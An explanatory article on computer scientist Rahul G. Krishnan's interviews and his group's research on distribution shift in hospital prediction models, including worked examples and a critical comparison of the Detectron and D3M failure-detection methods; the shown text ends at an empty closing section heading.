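# Rahul G. Krishnan on reliability, distribution shift and the safe use of AI in hospitals

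## Who is Rahul Krishnan, and where has he spoken about clinical AI?

Rahul G. Krishnan is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who develops machine learning methods for medicine. Some of his work is on clinical models, which learn from past patient records to predict something about a new patient, such as the risk of death within 14 days. Such a model reflects the patients, treatments and habits of one place at one time. Hospitals change, so a model that predicted well in testing may predict badly a year later, even if the software has no fault. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Krishnan's group has published methods for detecting harmful shifts, and he has discussed the problem, usually briefly, in interviews since 2022.

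Krishnan earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the University of Toronto and a master's in computer science at New York University. He completed his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020 under David Sontag, in the Clinical ML Group. According to the University of Toronto's *LMP expands Artificial Intelligence expertise by welcoming Rahul Krishnan* (2021), his thesis applied deep generative models, neural networks that learn how data are generated, to electronic health records. He then spent a year at Microsoft Research New England working on problems in oncology, including how to represent digitised images of tissue. In July 2021 he became an assistant professor in Toronto's departments of Computer Science and Laboratory Medicine and Pathobiology, and joined the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. According to *Rahul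 G. Krishnan*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, he has held a CIFAR-funded chair since 2021 and a Canada Research Chair in Computational Medicine since 2023.

### The interviews

Krishnan has made most of his public remarks about clinical models in three interviews. The earliest is *De-Mystifying Healthcare AI with Rahul Krishnan*, in which he was interviewed by Sanjana Basu, an investor at Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The excerpt published on the firm's blog contains his most direct remarks on models that fail when patient data change.

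The interview post is undated but most likely comes from late June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Basu announced the series in May 2022 in *Healthcare, the top-funded sector in AI*, promising it for "the coming weeks". The post's news digest also summarises *A 'Digital Twin' Of Earth Will Soon Monitor the Planet's Health* by Soumya Duggal (2022), which came out on 21 June. In the interview, Krishnan talks mainly about risk scores, which are used to warn clinicians of a coming bad outcome, and describes medical uses of large language models as just beginning.

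Radical Ventures has a commercial interest in the subject. Basu's announcement lists the firm's health investments, including Signal 1, a hospital AI company that Radical's co-founder Tomi Poutanen launched in 2022. Poutanen also co-wrote a 2023 paper on electronic health records with Krishnan and others, which appears in the Vector Institute's *Rahul G. Krishnan*. Basu also mentions in the questions that Krishnan advises several AI startups. The answers are still Krishnan's own words, and they are not all promotional. He asks whether a hospital could trust the kind of score his lab was designing.

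The other two interviews came about a week apart in spring 2023, after Amazon awarded Krishnan $85,000 to study AI in health care. CTV News' *Toronto scientist gets big award to study artificial intelligence in health care* is a news report that quotes him, so the reporter chose which of his remarks to include. Headlines published alongside it, about the sixth day of a federal workers' strike and Tucker Carlson's departure from Fox News, suggest it was published on 24 April 2023. In the report, Krishnan discusses regulation, bias and how standards of care change.

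Toronto Life's *I can see a world where we end up with robot doctors* is a question-and-answer interview with Krishnan by the journalist Anthony Milton, which the magazine edited for length and clarity. T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's centre for AI in medicine, dates the interview to 2 May 2023 in its press list, *In the Media*. Krishnan said he could see such a world if AI models "are tested and validated in the future". The headline omits that condition, which makes him sound much more optimistic than he was.

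A fourth, less noticed piece is Cormac Rea's article for the university's Data Sciences Institute about a project on liver transplant waiting lists, which Krishnan leads with the physician Mamatha Bhat. In it, Krishnan describes a score already in clinical use that became "less calibrated" as the patient population changed, meaning that its numbers matched patients' real risks less well. T-CAIREM lists the article under 28 January 2025, but he probably spoke some months earlier, because he mentions a grant from "February this year", which must mean February 2024 or earlier.

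None of these pieces mentions Detectron or D3M, his group's two methods for detecting a failing model. Detectron appeared at a conference in 2023, and D3M at another in 2025, more than two years after the Toronto Life interview. The evidence for how the methods work is in the papers, whose claims Krishnan shares with several co-authors.

### Profiles, the podcast and the talks

In his own writing, Krishnan links Detectron and D3M to hospital use mainly on his University of Toronto homepage. He states there that deployment in medicine "requires creating tools to detect model failures", and names the two methods as examples. The page is in the first person and lists work from 2026, so it is a more current statement of his views than any of the interviews. However, the point takes up only one sentence in a list of research interests that starts with causal machine learning.

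The University of Toronto's profiles need more care, because staff often write them in the third person. *Rahul G. Krishnan*, for instance, describes him as seeking algorithms that make "safe, reliable and eventually causal predictions", which is a fair guide to his interests but not a quotation from him. *Humans of LMP* (2022) has his own answers, from April 2022. They cover his route into the field and his wish to forecast what might happen to a patient, such as how a cancer might grow and spread. He does not discuss model failure in them.

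In April 2024 Krishnan and Beth Coleman, a Toronto scholar of technology and society, launched the podcast *What Now? AI*. The University of Toronto's *How will AI change our world?* names five guests: the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientist Roger Grosse, the pharmacy professor Christine Allen, the family physician Andrew Pinto, and Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere. In general comments at the launch, Krishnan said he wanted listeners to understand that no one group owns the technology and that people from every discipline can take part.

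The third episode deals with health care. Every quotation in the University of Toronto's accompanying article, *What Now?*, comes from Allen or Pinto. Allen speaks about using AI to find new drug formulations, and Pinto about using it to find the patients who most need attention. Krishnan co-hosted the conversation, which does not mean he shares either view.

His media page on the University of Toronto site lists further appearances without dates: two CTV News items, an interview for CBC's podcast *The Current*, quotations in CBC and Toronto Today stories, and a Walrus Talk titled "What should we do with AI?". The list omits the Radical Ventures interview, Rea's article, and a short CIFAR video from March 2026 in which, according to T-CAIREM, he explains research on breaking down silos in health care.

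The same page lists his invited talks by month, and their titles often refer to trust or failure. In March 2023 he gave "Auditing predictive models in healthcare" at a workshop of the Vector Institute and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and in June he gave "Trustworthy ML in Healthcare" at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In February 2024 he gave "Guardrails for detecting model failures in medicine" at a Kaiser Permanente medical centre. By July 2025 he was using the title "Reliable Decision Making in Medicine" for a talk at University College London and a keynote in Munich.

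These titles show a lasting interest, but not the main one on his list. Of the 23 talks he records for 2024 and 2025, 13 have some form of the word "causal" in the title, and only one title mentions model failures. What he told an audience may also have differed from the title he lists. For example, he lists a September 2021 talk at the Temerty Centre (T-CAIREM) as "Machine Learning for Chronic Disease Management", but the event notice, the University of Toronto's *Temerty Centre Speaker Series* (2021), gives the title as "Machine learning for precision oncology", with an abstract about multiple myeloma and tissue images.

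### The basic terms

One example can explain most of the technical vocabulary in Krishnan's field. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die within 14 days. The inputs, X, are the data in the patient's record at that moment, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and diagnoses. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient dies within 14 days and 0 if not. The model estimates P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the record.

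A hospital's data depends on P(X), the mix of patients it sees, and P(Y|X), what happens to patients with a given record. Their product is the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and use, because P(X), P(Y|X) or both have changed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more older patients may arrive after a nearby hospital closes. An 80-year-old with a certain set of test results is at the same risk as before, but there are more such patients. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. If doctors adopt a new treatment that lowers the risk for older patients, an older patient with the same record is less likely to die than before.

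The two behave differently. In an invented example, the model has correctly learned that 2% of patients under 75 and 10% of patients aged 75 and over die within 14 days.

| Situation | Patients 75 and over | Their true risk | Actual deaths per 1,000 patients | Deaths the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 10% | 36 | 36 |
| Covariate shift: older patients arrive | 50% | 10% | 60 | 60 |
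| Concept shift: new treatment | 20% | 6% | 28 | 36 |

In the covariate shift, deaths rise by two thirds, but the model's predictions stay accurate because it had already learned the risk in each age group. In the concept shift, the patients look exactly as they did in training, but the predictions are wrong. A check that only compares incoming records with the training records would raise an unnecessary alarm in the first case and miss the errors in the second.

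Covariate shift can still do harm when it brings in more patients of a kind that was rare in the training data. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients in the training data were over 90, and the model gave them the same 10% risk of death as everyone else over 75, when their true risk was 25%. It would have predicted one death among those ten when two or three occurred, an error too small to notice. If the hospital later admits 100 such patients in every 1,000, the model will predict 10 deaths among them and 25 will occur. The relation between age and risk hasn't changed. The model always underestimated this group's risk, and the group is now large enough for the error to matter. A shift is harmful, or deteriorating, when it makes a model's predictions worse, and many shifts do not.

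Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the record contains. If it has a field for the new treatment, and some patients in the training data received it, wider use of the treatment changes the mix of inputs and counts as covariate shift. Without that field, the same change in practice is a concept shift. The harm depends on how the hospital uses the model's scores. After the new treatment arrives, the model in the table still correctly ranks older patients above younger ones, so a team that sees the highest-risk patients first is little affected, but a team that acts on every score above 8% would now be acting on patients whose true risk is 6%.

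A hospital can check whether a model has deteriorated by comparing its predictions with labels, the true outcomes for individual patients. Here a survivor's label arrives 14 days after admission, when staff have already used the prediction. A hospital that admits 100 patients a day will have made 1,400 predictions before it has the complete labels for the first day's patients. The wait is far longer for outcomes that take years, such as the failure of a transplanted organ. Labels can also mislead once staff act on a prediction. If a warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the record shows a survivor, and the warning looks like a mistake.

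A monitor is a second program that watches the clinical model and raises an alarm when it detects what may be a harmful shift. Its true positive rate is how often it raises an alarm when there is a harmful shift, and its false positive rate is how often it raises one when there is none. Both rates refer to alarms about the model, not the model's warnings about patients. An alarm over a harmless shift, such as the table's example of older patients arriving, counts as a false positive.

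Neither number means much alone, since a monitor that always sounded an alarm would have a true positive rate of 100%. Even a low false positive rate can be a burden when harmful shifts are rare. If a monitor runs once a week with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%, and harmful shifts affect the model for four weeks of the year, it will on average sound an alarm in three of those weeks and in two or three of the other 48. Nearly half of its alarms will therefore send staff looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

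## Why does Krishnan expect clinical models to fail when patients or practice change?

At the time of the Radical Ventures interview, Krishnan's lab was working with clinicians at Toronto's University Health Network to design risk scores from past patient records. Krishnan said a model works on data similar to its training data but "can fail in unexpected ways when patterns in patient data change".

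The failures are unexpected partly because people often can't see what a model relies on. Many older risk scores are simple equations that combine a few measurements chosen by experts, whereas a machine learning model finds its own patterns. Krishnan said in *Machine Learning and Healthcare*, an episode of the In the Loop podcast for computer science students, that a model might "latch onto combinations of those features" that clinicians don't know to be predictive. He said this often improves the predictions, but people can no longer interpret how the machine makes them. If a combination works only because of one hospital's habits, staff may not find out until those habits change.

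### What changes, and how it misleads a model

Krishnan told Radical Ventures that it is hard to learn a useful model from a single hospital's data, because the data reflect how that hospital operates. Doctors decide which tests to order and when, so a patient's record reflects their routines as well as the patient's condition. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), which Krishnan co-wrote, cites a well-known case in which neural networks learned to recognise pneumonia partly from hospital-specific markers on X-ray images, because the markers and the disease often occurred together in the training data. The networks struggled with images that lacked the markers.

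The data also reflect patients' access to care and the quality of that care. Someone without a family doctor may reach hospital later in an illness, with few earlier test results. A missing test result could mean that a doctor thought the test was unnecessary or that the patient never saw a doctor.

Most people go to the doctor only when they are ill, so a hospital has only what Krishnan called "vignettes" of a patient's history. He linked this to missing data and selection bias, which arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from those outside it. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a city have the same age and the same slightly abnormal blood test. One hundred of them feel very ill, and 20 of those die within a year. The other 900 feel well, and nine of them die within a year. If only the people who feel ill go to hospital, and their records don't mention how they feel,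 a model trained on those records will learn that this blood test means a 20% risk of death within a year. If the hospital then opens a screening clinic and the 900 who feel well come in, the model will predict 180 deaths among them instead of nine.

Medicine is also "a field that is not static", Krishnan told CTV News, and the standard of care changes over time. He was explaining why he wanted to study the use of language models in health record software, but the point applies equally to risk scores. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of AI for lung sounds, reports second-hand that a widely used sepsis-alert system had to be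 switched off during the pandemic because it could not adapt to the changed mix of patients.

In the interviews, Krishnan does not classify these causes as covariate shift or concept shift. Each of them can change P(X), and whether it also changes P(Y|X) depends largely on what is missing from the record, as with the new treatment in the earlier example.

| Cause | Change in the mix of records | When the risk for a given record also changes |
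|---|---|---|
| Different hospital routines | Some tests become more or less common | A test or marker goes with illness at one hospital but not another |
| Different access to care | Different people arrive, with more or fewer past results | Patients arrive later in an illness, and the record doesn't show it |
| A change in who seeks care | More healthy people appear, for example through screening | The record omits the reason they came |
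| A new standard of care | More records list the new treatment | The record has no field for the treatment |

### The kidney transplant waiting list

A model can pick up bias from its training data, just as it can pick up a hospital's routines. Krishnan told Toronto Life that if the data contain real-world biases, there is a danger of those biases "getting built into the system". He gave CTV News the example of racial disparity on the kidney transplant waiting list. According to the CTV report, Black people in the United States are four times as likely as white people to develop kidney failure, yet less likely to receive a transplant.

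Other research supports the example. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* found that non-Hispanic Black patients with kidney failure were 14% less likely to be on the waiting list than non-Hispanic white patients. Among those aged 18 to 29, the gap was 27%. Plantinga (2024) reports in *Inequality through the pipeline* that 23% of Black patients with end-stage kidney disease in the US have a transplant, compared with 38% of white patients. The causes include poverty, lack of insurance, discrimination and mistrust of medicine.

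The formula doctors used to estimate kidney function also contributed. Doctors estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula used to adjust for race as well. It gave a Black patient a healthier score than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex, which could delay a place on the transplant waiting list. The US transplant network banned such formulas in July 2022, and later required hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost.

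More than 21,000 candidates received credit, gaining a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. But fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, perhaps partly because of missing records. At one transplant centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible patients lacked the laboratory results they needed to claim credit.

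A machine learning model could learn the same disparity from records made under the old formula, even though the formula itself did not use machine learning. Suppose developers train a model to predict which patients doctors will put on the list. If doctors listed Black patients less often than white patients with equally poor kidneys, the model will give Black patients lower scores. It will also look accurate, because its accuracy is measured against the doctors' past decisions. Removing race from the inputs may not help if other fields, such as insurance or postcode, carry much of the same information.

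Correcting the formula can itself cause a concept shift. Suppose the old adjustment raised a Black patient's score from 17 to 20, where a lower score means worse kidney function. A model trained on those records would associate a Black patient's score of 20 with the outlook of someone at 17. Once the hospital drops the adjustment, a Black patient recorded at 20 has an unadjusted score of 20, and the model overestimates their risk until someone retrains it.

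Even when the labels are sound, average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients in a majority group and 65% of 100 patients in a minority group, its overall accuracy is 92%. At a hospital where the two groups are equal in size, its overall accuracy would be 80%. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* warns of this problem and adds that hospitals often do not measure the characteristics that define the relevant groups.

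Krishnan told CTV News that Canada doesn't have enough data on subgroup identities. Without those data, a hospital could calculate the 92% in this example but not the 65%. Even so, he said, "I think it's naive to say there is no disparity." He said on In the Loop that his lab looks beyond accuracy for liver transplants. It uses a simulator to see which patients would receive a liver under different risk scores, and compares their characteristics.

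### Evidence from seven Toronto-area hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Amrit Krishnan (not Rahul) and colleagues tested how such changes affect a clinical model. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals, from January 2010 to August 2020. A York University news release, republished by Healthcare in Europe as *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals*, gives the same number as patient encounters, not patients.

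The team trained a neural network to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. To simulate a shift, the researchers trained the model on one type of hospital, patient group or period and tested it on another. They measured performance partly by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

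Some of the model's clearest losses in accuracy came when doctors changed how often they ordered routine tests, which fits Krishnan's argument about hospital routines well. When the number of BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, changed at one hospital, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders. A change in the number of D-dimer tests, which help diagnose blood clots, came with falls of 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers.

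Some changes caused no detectable shift, such as when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. The researchers found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but not for the COVID-19 period as a whole. Models transferred successfully from academic to community hospitals, but not from community to academic hospitals, where AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over.

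Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. The gain at community hospitals was slightly larger, at 0.05, when the team first trained the model on community hospitals alone. But as the team fine-tuned a model on more community records, its performance at academic hospitals got worse.

Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model whenever they detected a shift raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That gain is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.75 to 0.87 that the paper reports for the main diagnostic groups it discusses. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is barely better than guessing. The evidence that shifts can do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that updating helps this much.

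The study was a simulation on old records, so it doesn't show what happens when staff act on the predictions. It compared performance by diagnosis, age and sex, but not by race or income, so it can't test for the disparities Krishnan described to CTV News.

### Moving a model between hospitals

Krishnan has also co-written work on making models less sensitive to these changes. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes Record2Vec, a method meant to make records from different intensive care units look more alike before a prediction model uses them. A large language model receives 48 hours of a patient's measurements and treatments and writes a short summary like the notes doctors hand over at the end of a shift. A second language model turns the summary into a fixed-length list of numbers, and an ordinary prediction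 model learns from that list. Neither language model needs retraining for a new hospital.

The team used three collections of intensive care records: MIMIC-IV (57,212 stays), HiRID (32,216) and PPICU (39,000). They trained prediction models on MIMIC-IV or HiRID and tested them on PPICU without using any of its labels. Conventional methods, which arrange measurements in an hourly grid and fill the gaps, predicted death with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87 when trained on PPICU itself, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, when trained on either of the other collections. Changes in patients and care may explain only part of this drop, because the collections also differ in which variables they contain.

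Record2Vec was best or tied for best in all ten transfer comparisons, but it still lost much of its accuracy. Its AUROC for predicting death was 0.72 after the move, compared with 0.89 when it was trained on PPICU data, and its error in forecasting patients' measurements rose more than tenfold. Its accuracy fell much less in predicting which drugs and blood tests patients would receive.

When Ji and colleagues skipped the summary and converted the raw record straight into numbers, the results were often best within one hospital but generally worst when the model moved to another. Their explanation is that the raw record keeps local details, which improve predictions at the original hospital but worsen them elsewhere. Adapting Record2Vec with only 16 labelled patients from the new hospital recovered much of the lost performance in several tests.

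To use the method, hospitals may have to send patient records to an outside language model or pay for enough computing power to run one themselves, and the summaries may take too long for urgent decisions. The researchers cannot yet say exactly what information a summary loses or predict when the method will work.

### Protecting small groups of patients

To and colleagues address subpopulation shift, in which groups make up different shares of the training data and the data the model is later used on. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so a model can do well by learning a rule that works for the majority. Their example is a model that tells cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. It is right about most cows but misclassifies cows in a desert.

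Their remedy is to learn several different rules. They keep the part of a neural network that turns an image or text into a list of features, f(x), and replace its final step with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype, p, for every class: a point among the features that represents a typical member. The closer an example is to a class's prototype, the more probable that class is:

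P(y|x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k))

Here D is a scaled distance, and the sum covers all the classes. Training penalises prototypes of the same class that are too similar, and each classifier learns from a different random sample. The final prediction is the average of all 15 classifiers' predictions. The method does not require information about which group each example belongs to.

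The team tested the new method on nine datasets and measured accuracy for the group on which a model did worst. They report an average of 73.9%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training averages 67.7% when it runs longer and uses more varied images, so some of the improvement is possible without the new method. Adding the prototypes to those same networks raises the average to 75.6%.

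The medical evidence comes from only one dataset, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, and the prototypes' gain there was small. The better ordinary training had already raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6%, and the prototypes added 1.2 points. On a dataset of online comments, the prototypes slightly reduced worst-group accuracy.

Using group labels still helped on most of the datasets where the team tried it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.7% on MetaShift, an image dataset, but fell slightly on CheXpert. The method therefore reduces but doesn't remove the need for the subgroup data that Krishnan says Canada lacks. It also learns from the outcomes in the training data, so it would not correct a waiting-list disparity already present in those outcomes.

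## How do his group's monitors detect a failing model before outcomes are known?

Detectron and D3M, the failure-detection tools that Krishnan names on his University of Toronto homepage, need no labels, so a hospital can check a model on this week's patients before their outcomes are known. Both tools rely on disagreement between models. Suppose two models are equally good on familiar patients but often make different predictions for new ones. Wherever they differ, at least one is wrong, and the familiar data can't show which. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which they differ.

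### Why a model's own uncertainty is not enough

A simpler monitor would use the probabilities that the model already produces. A rise in predicted risks of death near 50% might be a warning, because they suggest that the predictions are uncertain. This monitor could miss some failures, since a model can also make confident but wrong predictions about patients unlike any in its training data.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large 2019 comparison, by Ovadia and colleagues, of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, generally gave the best estimates. But every method's estimates got worse as covariate shift increased, which is when a hospital most needs them.

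### Detectron

Detectron, Ginsberg and colleagues' own method, trains a second model, g, to contradict the model in use, f, on a small batch of new patients without labels, Q. The second model is the same type as f and is also trained to predict the outcomes in f's labelled training data, P, correctly. Doing both is hard if the new patients resemble the old ones, because what g learns from P also applies to Q. If the new patients are unfamiliar, g can predict almost anything for them and still do well on P.

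Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower the better g meets both aims:

L = [Σ_P ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_Q ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))] / (|P| + |Q|)

|P| and |Q| are the numbers of patients in P and Q, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction when the outcome y is known, and ℓ̃ is a penalty for agreeing with f. With two outcomes, ℓ̃ treats the opposite of f's prediction as the right answer, so if f predicts survival, training pushes g towards predicting death. With N outcomes, ℓ̃ = −Σ log g_c(x) / (N − 1). The sum covers every outcome c except the one f predicts, so training pushes g to spread its probability evenly over the others.

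The weight λ is 1/(|Q| + 1), which Ginsberg and colleagues justify with a counting argument. Suppose g scores one point for each correct prediction on P and λ points for each disagreement on Q. With 20 new patients, λ is 1/21, so disagreeing about all 20 scores 20/21 of a point, less than the one point for a correct prediction on P. So g can't raise its score by giving up accuracy on familiar patients to gain disagreements. The actual loss uses probabilities, not points, so the argument is only a guide. Detectron also stops training g if its performance on a separate set of familiar patients falls by more than 5%.

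A single g may miss some possible disagreements, so Detectron trains up to five models in turn, each on the new patients for whom all the earlier ones agreed with f. The disagreement rate is the share of Q on which at least one of these models disagrees with f.

The disagreement rate means little alone, because a flexible neural network can eventually learn to contradict f on any small batch. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 batches the same size as Q, made up of familiar patients that f did not train on. It raises an alarm if the rate for Q is above the 95th percentile of these results, which sets the false positive rate at 5%. In an invented example with batches of 20, the models disagree with f on eight patients or fewer in 95 of the 100 familiar batches. Detectron would then raise an alarm if they disagreed on 13 of the 20 new patients, but not if they disagreed on seven.

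Ginsberg and colleagues prove that higher disagreement on new patients implies covariate shift, but the proof applies to a stricter test that trains g on some of the new patients and counts disagreements on others. With only ten patients, that split would leave very few to count, so Detectron trains g and counts disagreements on all ten, and relies on the calibration to keep the comparison fair.

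A second version of Detectron uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is split between the outcomes. For each patient, it averages the probabilities from f and the other models and calculates −Σ p log p. It then checks whether these values differ from those for familiar patients by more than chance would explain. Entropy keeps information that a simple count of disagreements loses, since predicted risks of 51% and 99% both count as predicting death. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend the entropy version for detecting shifts but find the disagreement rate easier to interpret.

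### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training at every check. Patient records are sensitive, so a hospital may be unable to keep them for this purpose. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which Krishnan co-wrote, describes D3M, a monitor that needs neither the original data nor repeated training. D3M draws many alternative predictions from the model in use instead of training a second model.

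This requires a neural network with a special last layer. For each patient, an ordinary network calculates one score per outcome and turns the scores into probabilities. D3M's last layer instead produces a bell curve of plausible scores for each outcome, and the model bases its normal prediction on the average over these curves. The change reduces accuracy only slightly. On a heart disease dataset, the model was right for 76% of patients, compared with 77% for an ordinary network.

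Before the hospital starts using the model, D3M calibrates itself on familiar patients whom the model did not train on. It takes a batch of them and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions by drawing scores from the curves and then drawing outcomes at random according to the resulting probabilities. It compares each set with the model's normal predictions and records the highest disagreement rate. After repeating this for 1,000 batches, it sets the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. Once the model is in use, D3M finds the highest disagreement rate for each batch of new patients in the same way and raises an alarm if that rate reaches the threshold.

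In an invented example, each batch has ten patients and D3M generates only three alternative sets of predictions. For one familiar batch, these sets differ from the normal predictions on two, four and three patients, so D3M records the highest rate, 40%. Only one familiar batch in ten reaches 50%, which becomes the threshold. For a later batch of new patients, the sets differ on two, six and three patients. The highest rate is now 60%, which is above the threshold, so D3M raises an alarm.

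These rates are high because D3M keeps the most extreme of many partly random sets, and they do not estimate how often the model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the randomness so that familiar data usually gave rates of 30% to 50%. Harmful shifts often added five to ten percentage points.

On the largest image dataset they tested, calibrating D3M took about a fifteenth of the computation that Detectron needed. But D3M is sensitive to its settings, which shifts much of the work to finding good ones before the model goes into use. D3M also requires a neural network, whereas Detectron can monitor models made of decision trees, which often do better on tables of patient data.

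D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version in which every alternative is about as accurate as the original model. In practice the alternatives are less accurate, so the case for D3M depends mainly on experiments. On the heart disease data, the alternatives that disagreed most with the model were right for 65% of patients, compared with 76% for the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M to a "miscalibrated balance scale" because the same error affects familiar and new patients. The comparison between the two groups can therefore still work, but D3M may miss more of the harmful shifts.

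### Detecting harmful shifts from a few cases

Both teams tested their monitors on two medical datasets. UCI Heart Disease contains data on 920 patients. Models learned to diagnose heart disease from nine measurements, such as age and blood pressure, in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach. Camelyon17 contains small microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which show cancer that has spread. Models trained on images from three hospitals, and the new images came from another hospital with different equipment.

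Both shifts were harmful in Ginsberg and colleagues' tests, lowering AUROC for heart disease from 0.88 to 0.70 and accuracy on Camelyon17 from 93% to 81%. The table shows each monitor's true positive rate. The false positive rate was up to 10% for D3M and 5% for Detectron and the other methods.

| Dataset | New cases | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best other method in Ginsberg and colleagues | D3M |
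|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% | 38% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% | 25% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% | 69% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 93% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% | 99% |

Detectron's advantage over the other methods was largest when there were few new cases, although with ten heart patients even the entropy version missed the shift more than half the time. It clearly helped to train models to disagree. With 20 images from Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift in 100% of runs, while the entropy of an ordinary deep ensemble revealed it in only 26%. The heart disease results are harder to compare, because Detectron monitored decision trees while most of the other methods monitored a neural network. The only other method that used trees nearly matched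 Detectron once there were 50 patients.

D3M's detection rate for heart disease varied widely between runs when batches were small. The standard deviation across ten runs was 19 percentage points with ten patients, 28 with 20 and 33 with 50, so the apparent fall in detection from 38% to 25% as the batch grew may be noise. Detection reached 93% with 100 patients and 99% with 200.

D3M's figures may also be too favourable. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false positive rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could do the same by discarding a badly calibrated monitor. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same shifts used in the test, and a hospital can't do that for a shift that hasn't happened.

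Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of D3M with other methods has a further problem. All 63 figures in their table for Detectron and six other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues had already published, including the margins of error. Those earlier results used a 5% false positive rate, whereas Nguyen and colleagues give 10% for these tests. Their appendix also describes a different setup for one of the methods, H-divergence, from the one Ginsberg and colleagues used, yet its scores are identical. Nguyen and colleagues most likely reused the earlier figures. If so, D3M had an easier test, because a monitor that is allowed more false alarms can also detect more shifts.

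The table also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which was usually stronger. Across three datasets (the third consists of everyday photographs) and three batch sizes, D3M has the best score in three of the nine comparisons. It would lead in only one if the entropy version were included. The results therefore support the claim that D3M is more practical than Detectron, but not that it is better at detecting failing models.

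### Ignoring harmless changes in hospital records

In these tests, both teams measured false positives on data that had not changed. A hospital also needs a monitor that raises no alarm when the patient population changes but the model still works. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GEMINI, a collection of general medicine records for more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Their model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 inputs, including test results from the first 48 hours after admission.

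They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Patients, test results and treatments changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's AUROC fell little or not at all. With batches of 200 patients, D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than two methods that measure only how far new data have moved from the old. This is the best evidence that D3M can ignore harmless shifts, although half-year averages could hide a short failure during a brief shift, like the one Subasri and colleagues found in April 2020.

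To create a harmful shift, the team trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Within 14 days, 0.8% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8% of the older ones. AUROC fell clearly as the share of older patients rose. D3M and every other method in the comparison detected the problem, which suggests that the test was easy. The test was also an unlikely scenario, since few hospitals would use a model trained only on younger adults for patients over 85.

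Nguyen and colleagues say the GEMINI results suggest D3M is ready for practical use. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from old records, one kind of prediction and one extreme harmful shift. They did not test whether D3M would catch a gradual decline in a model while a hospital was using it.

### What a monitor without labels can miss

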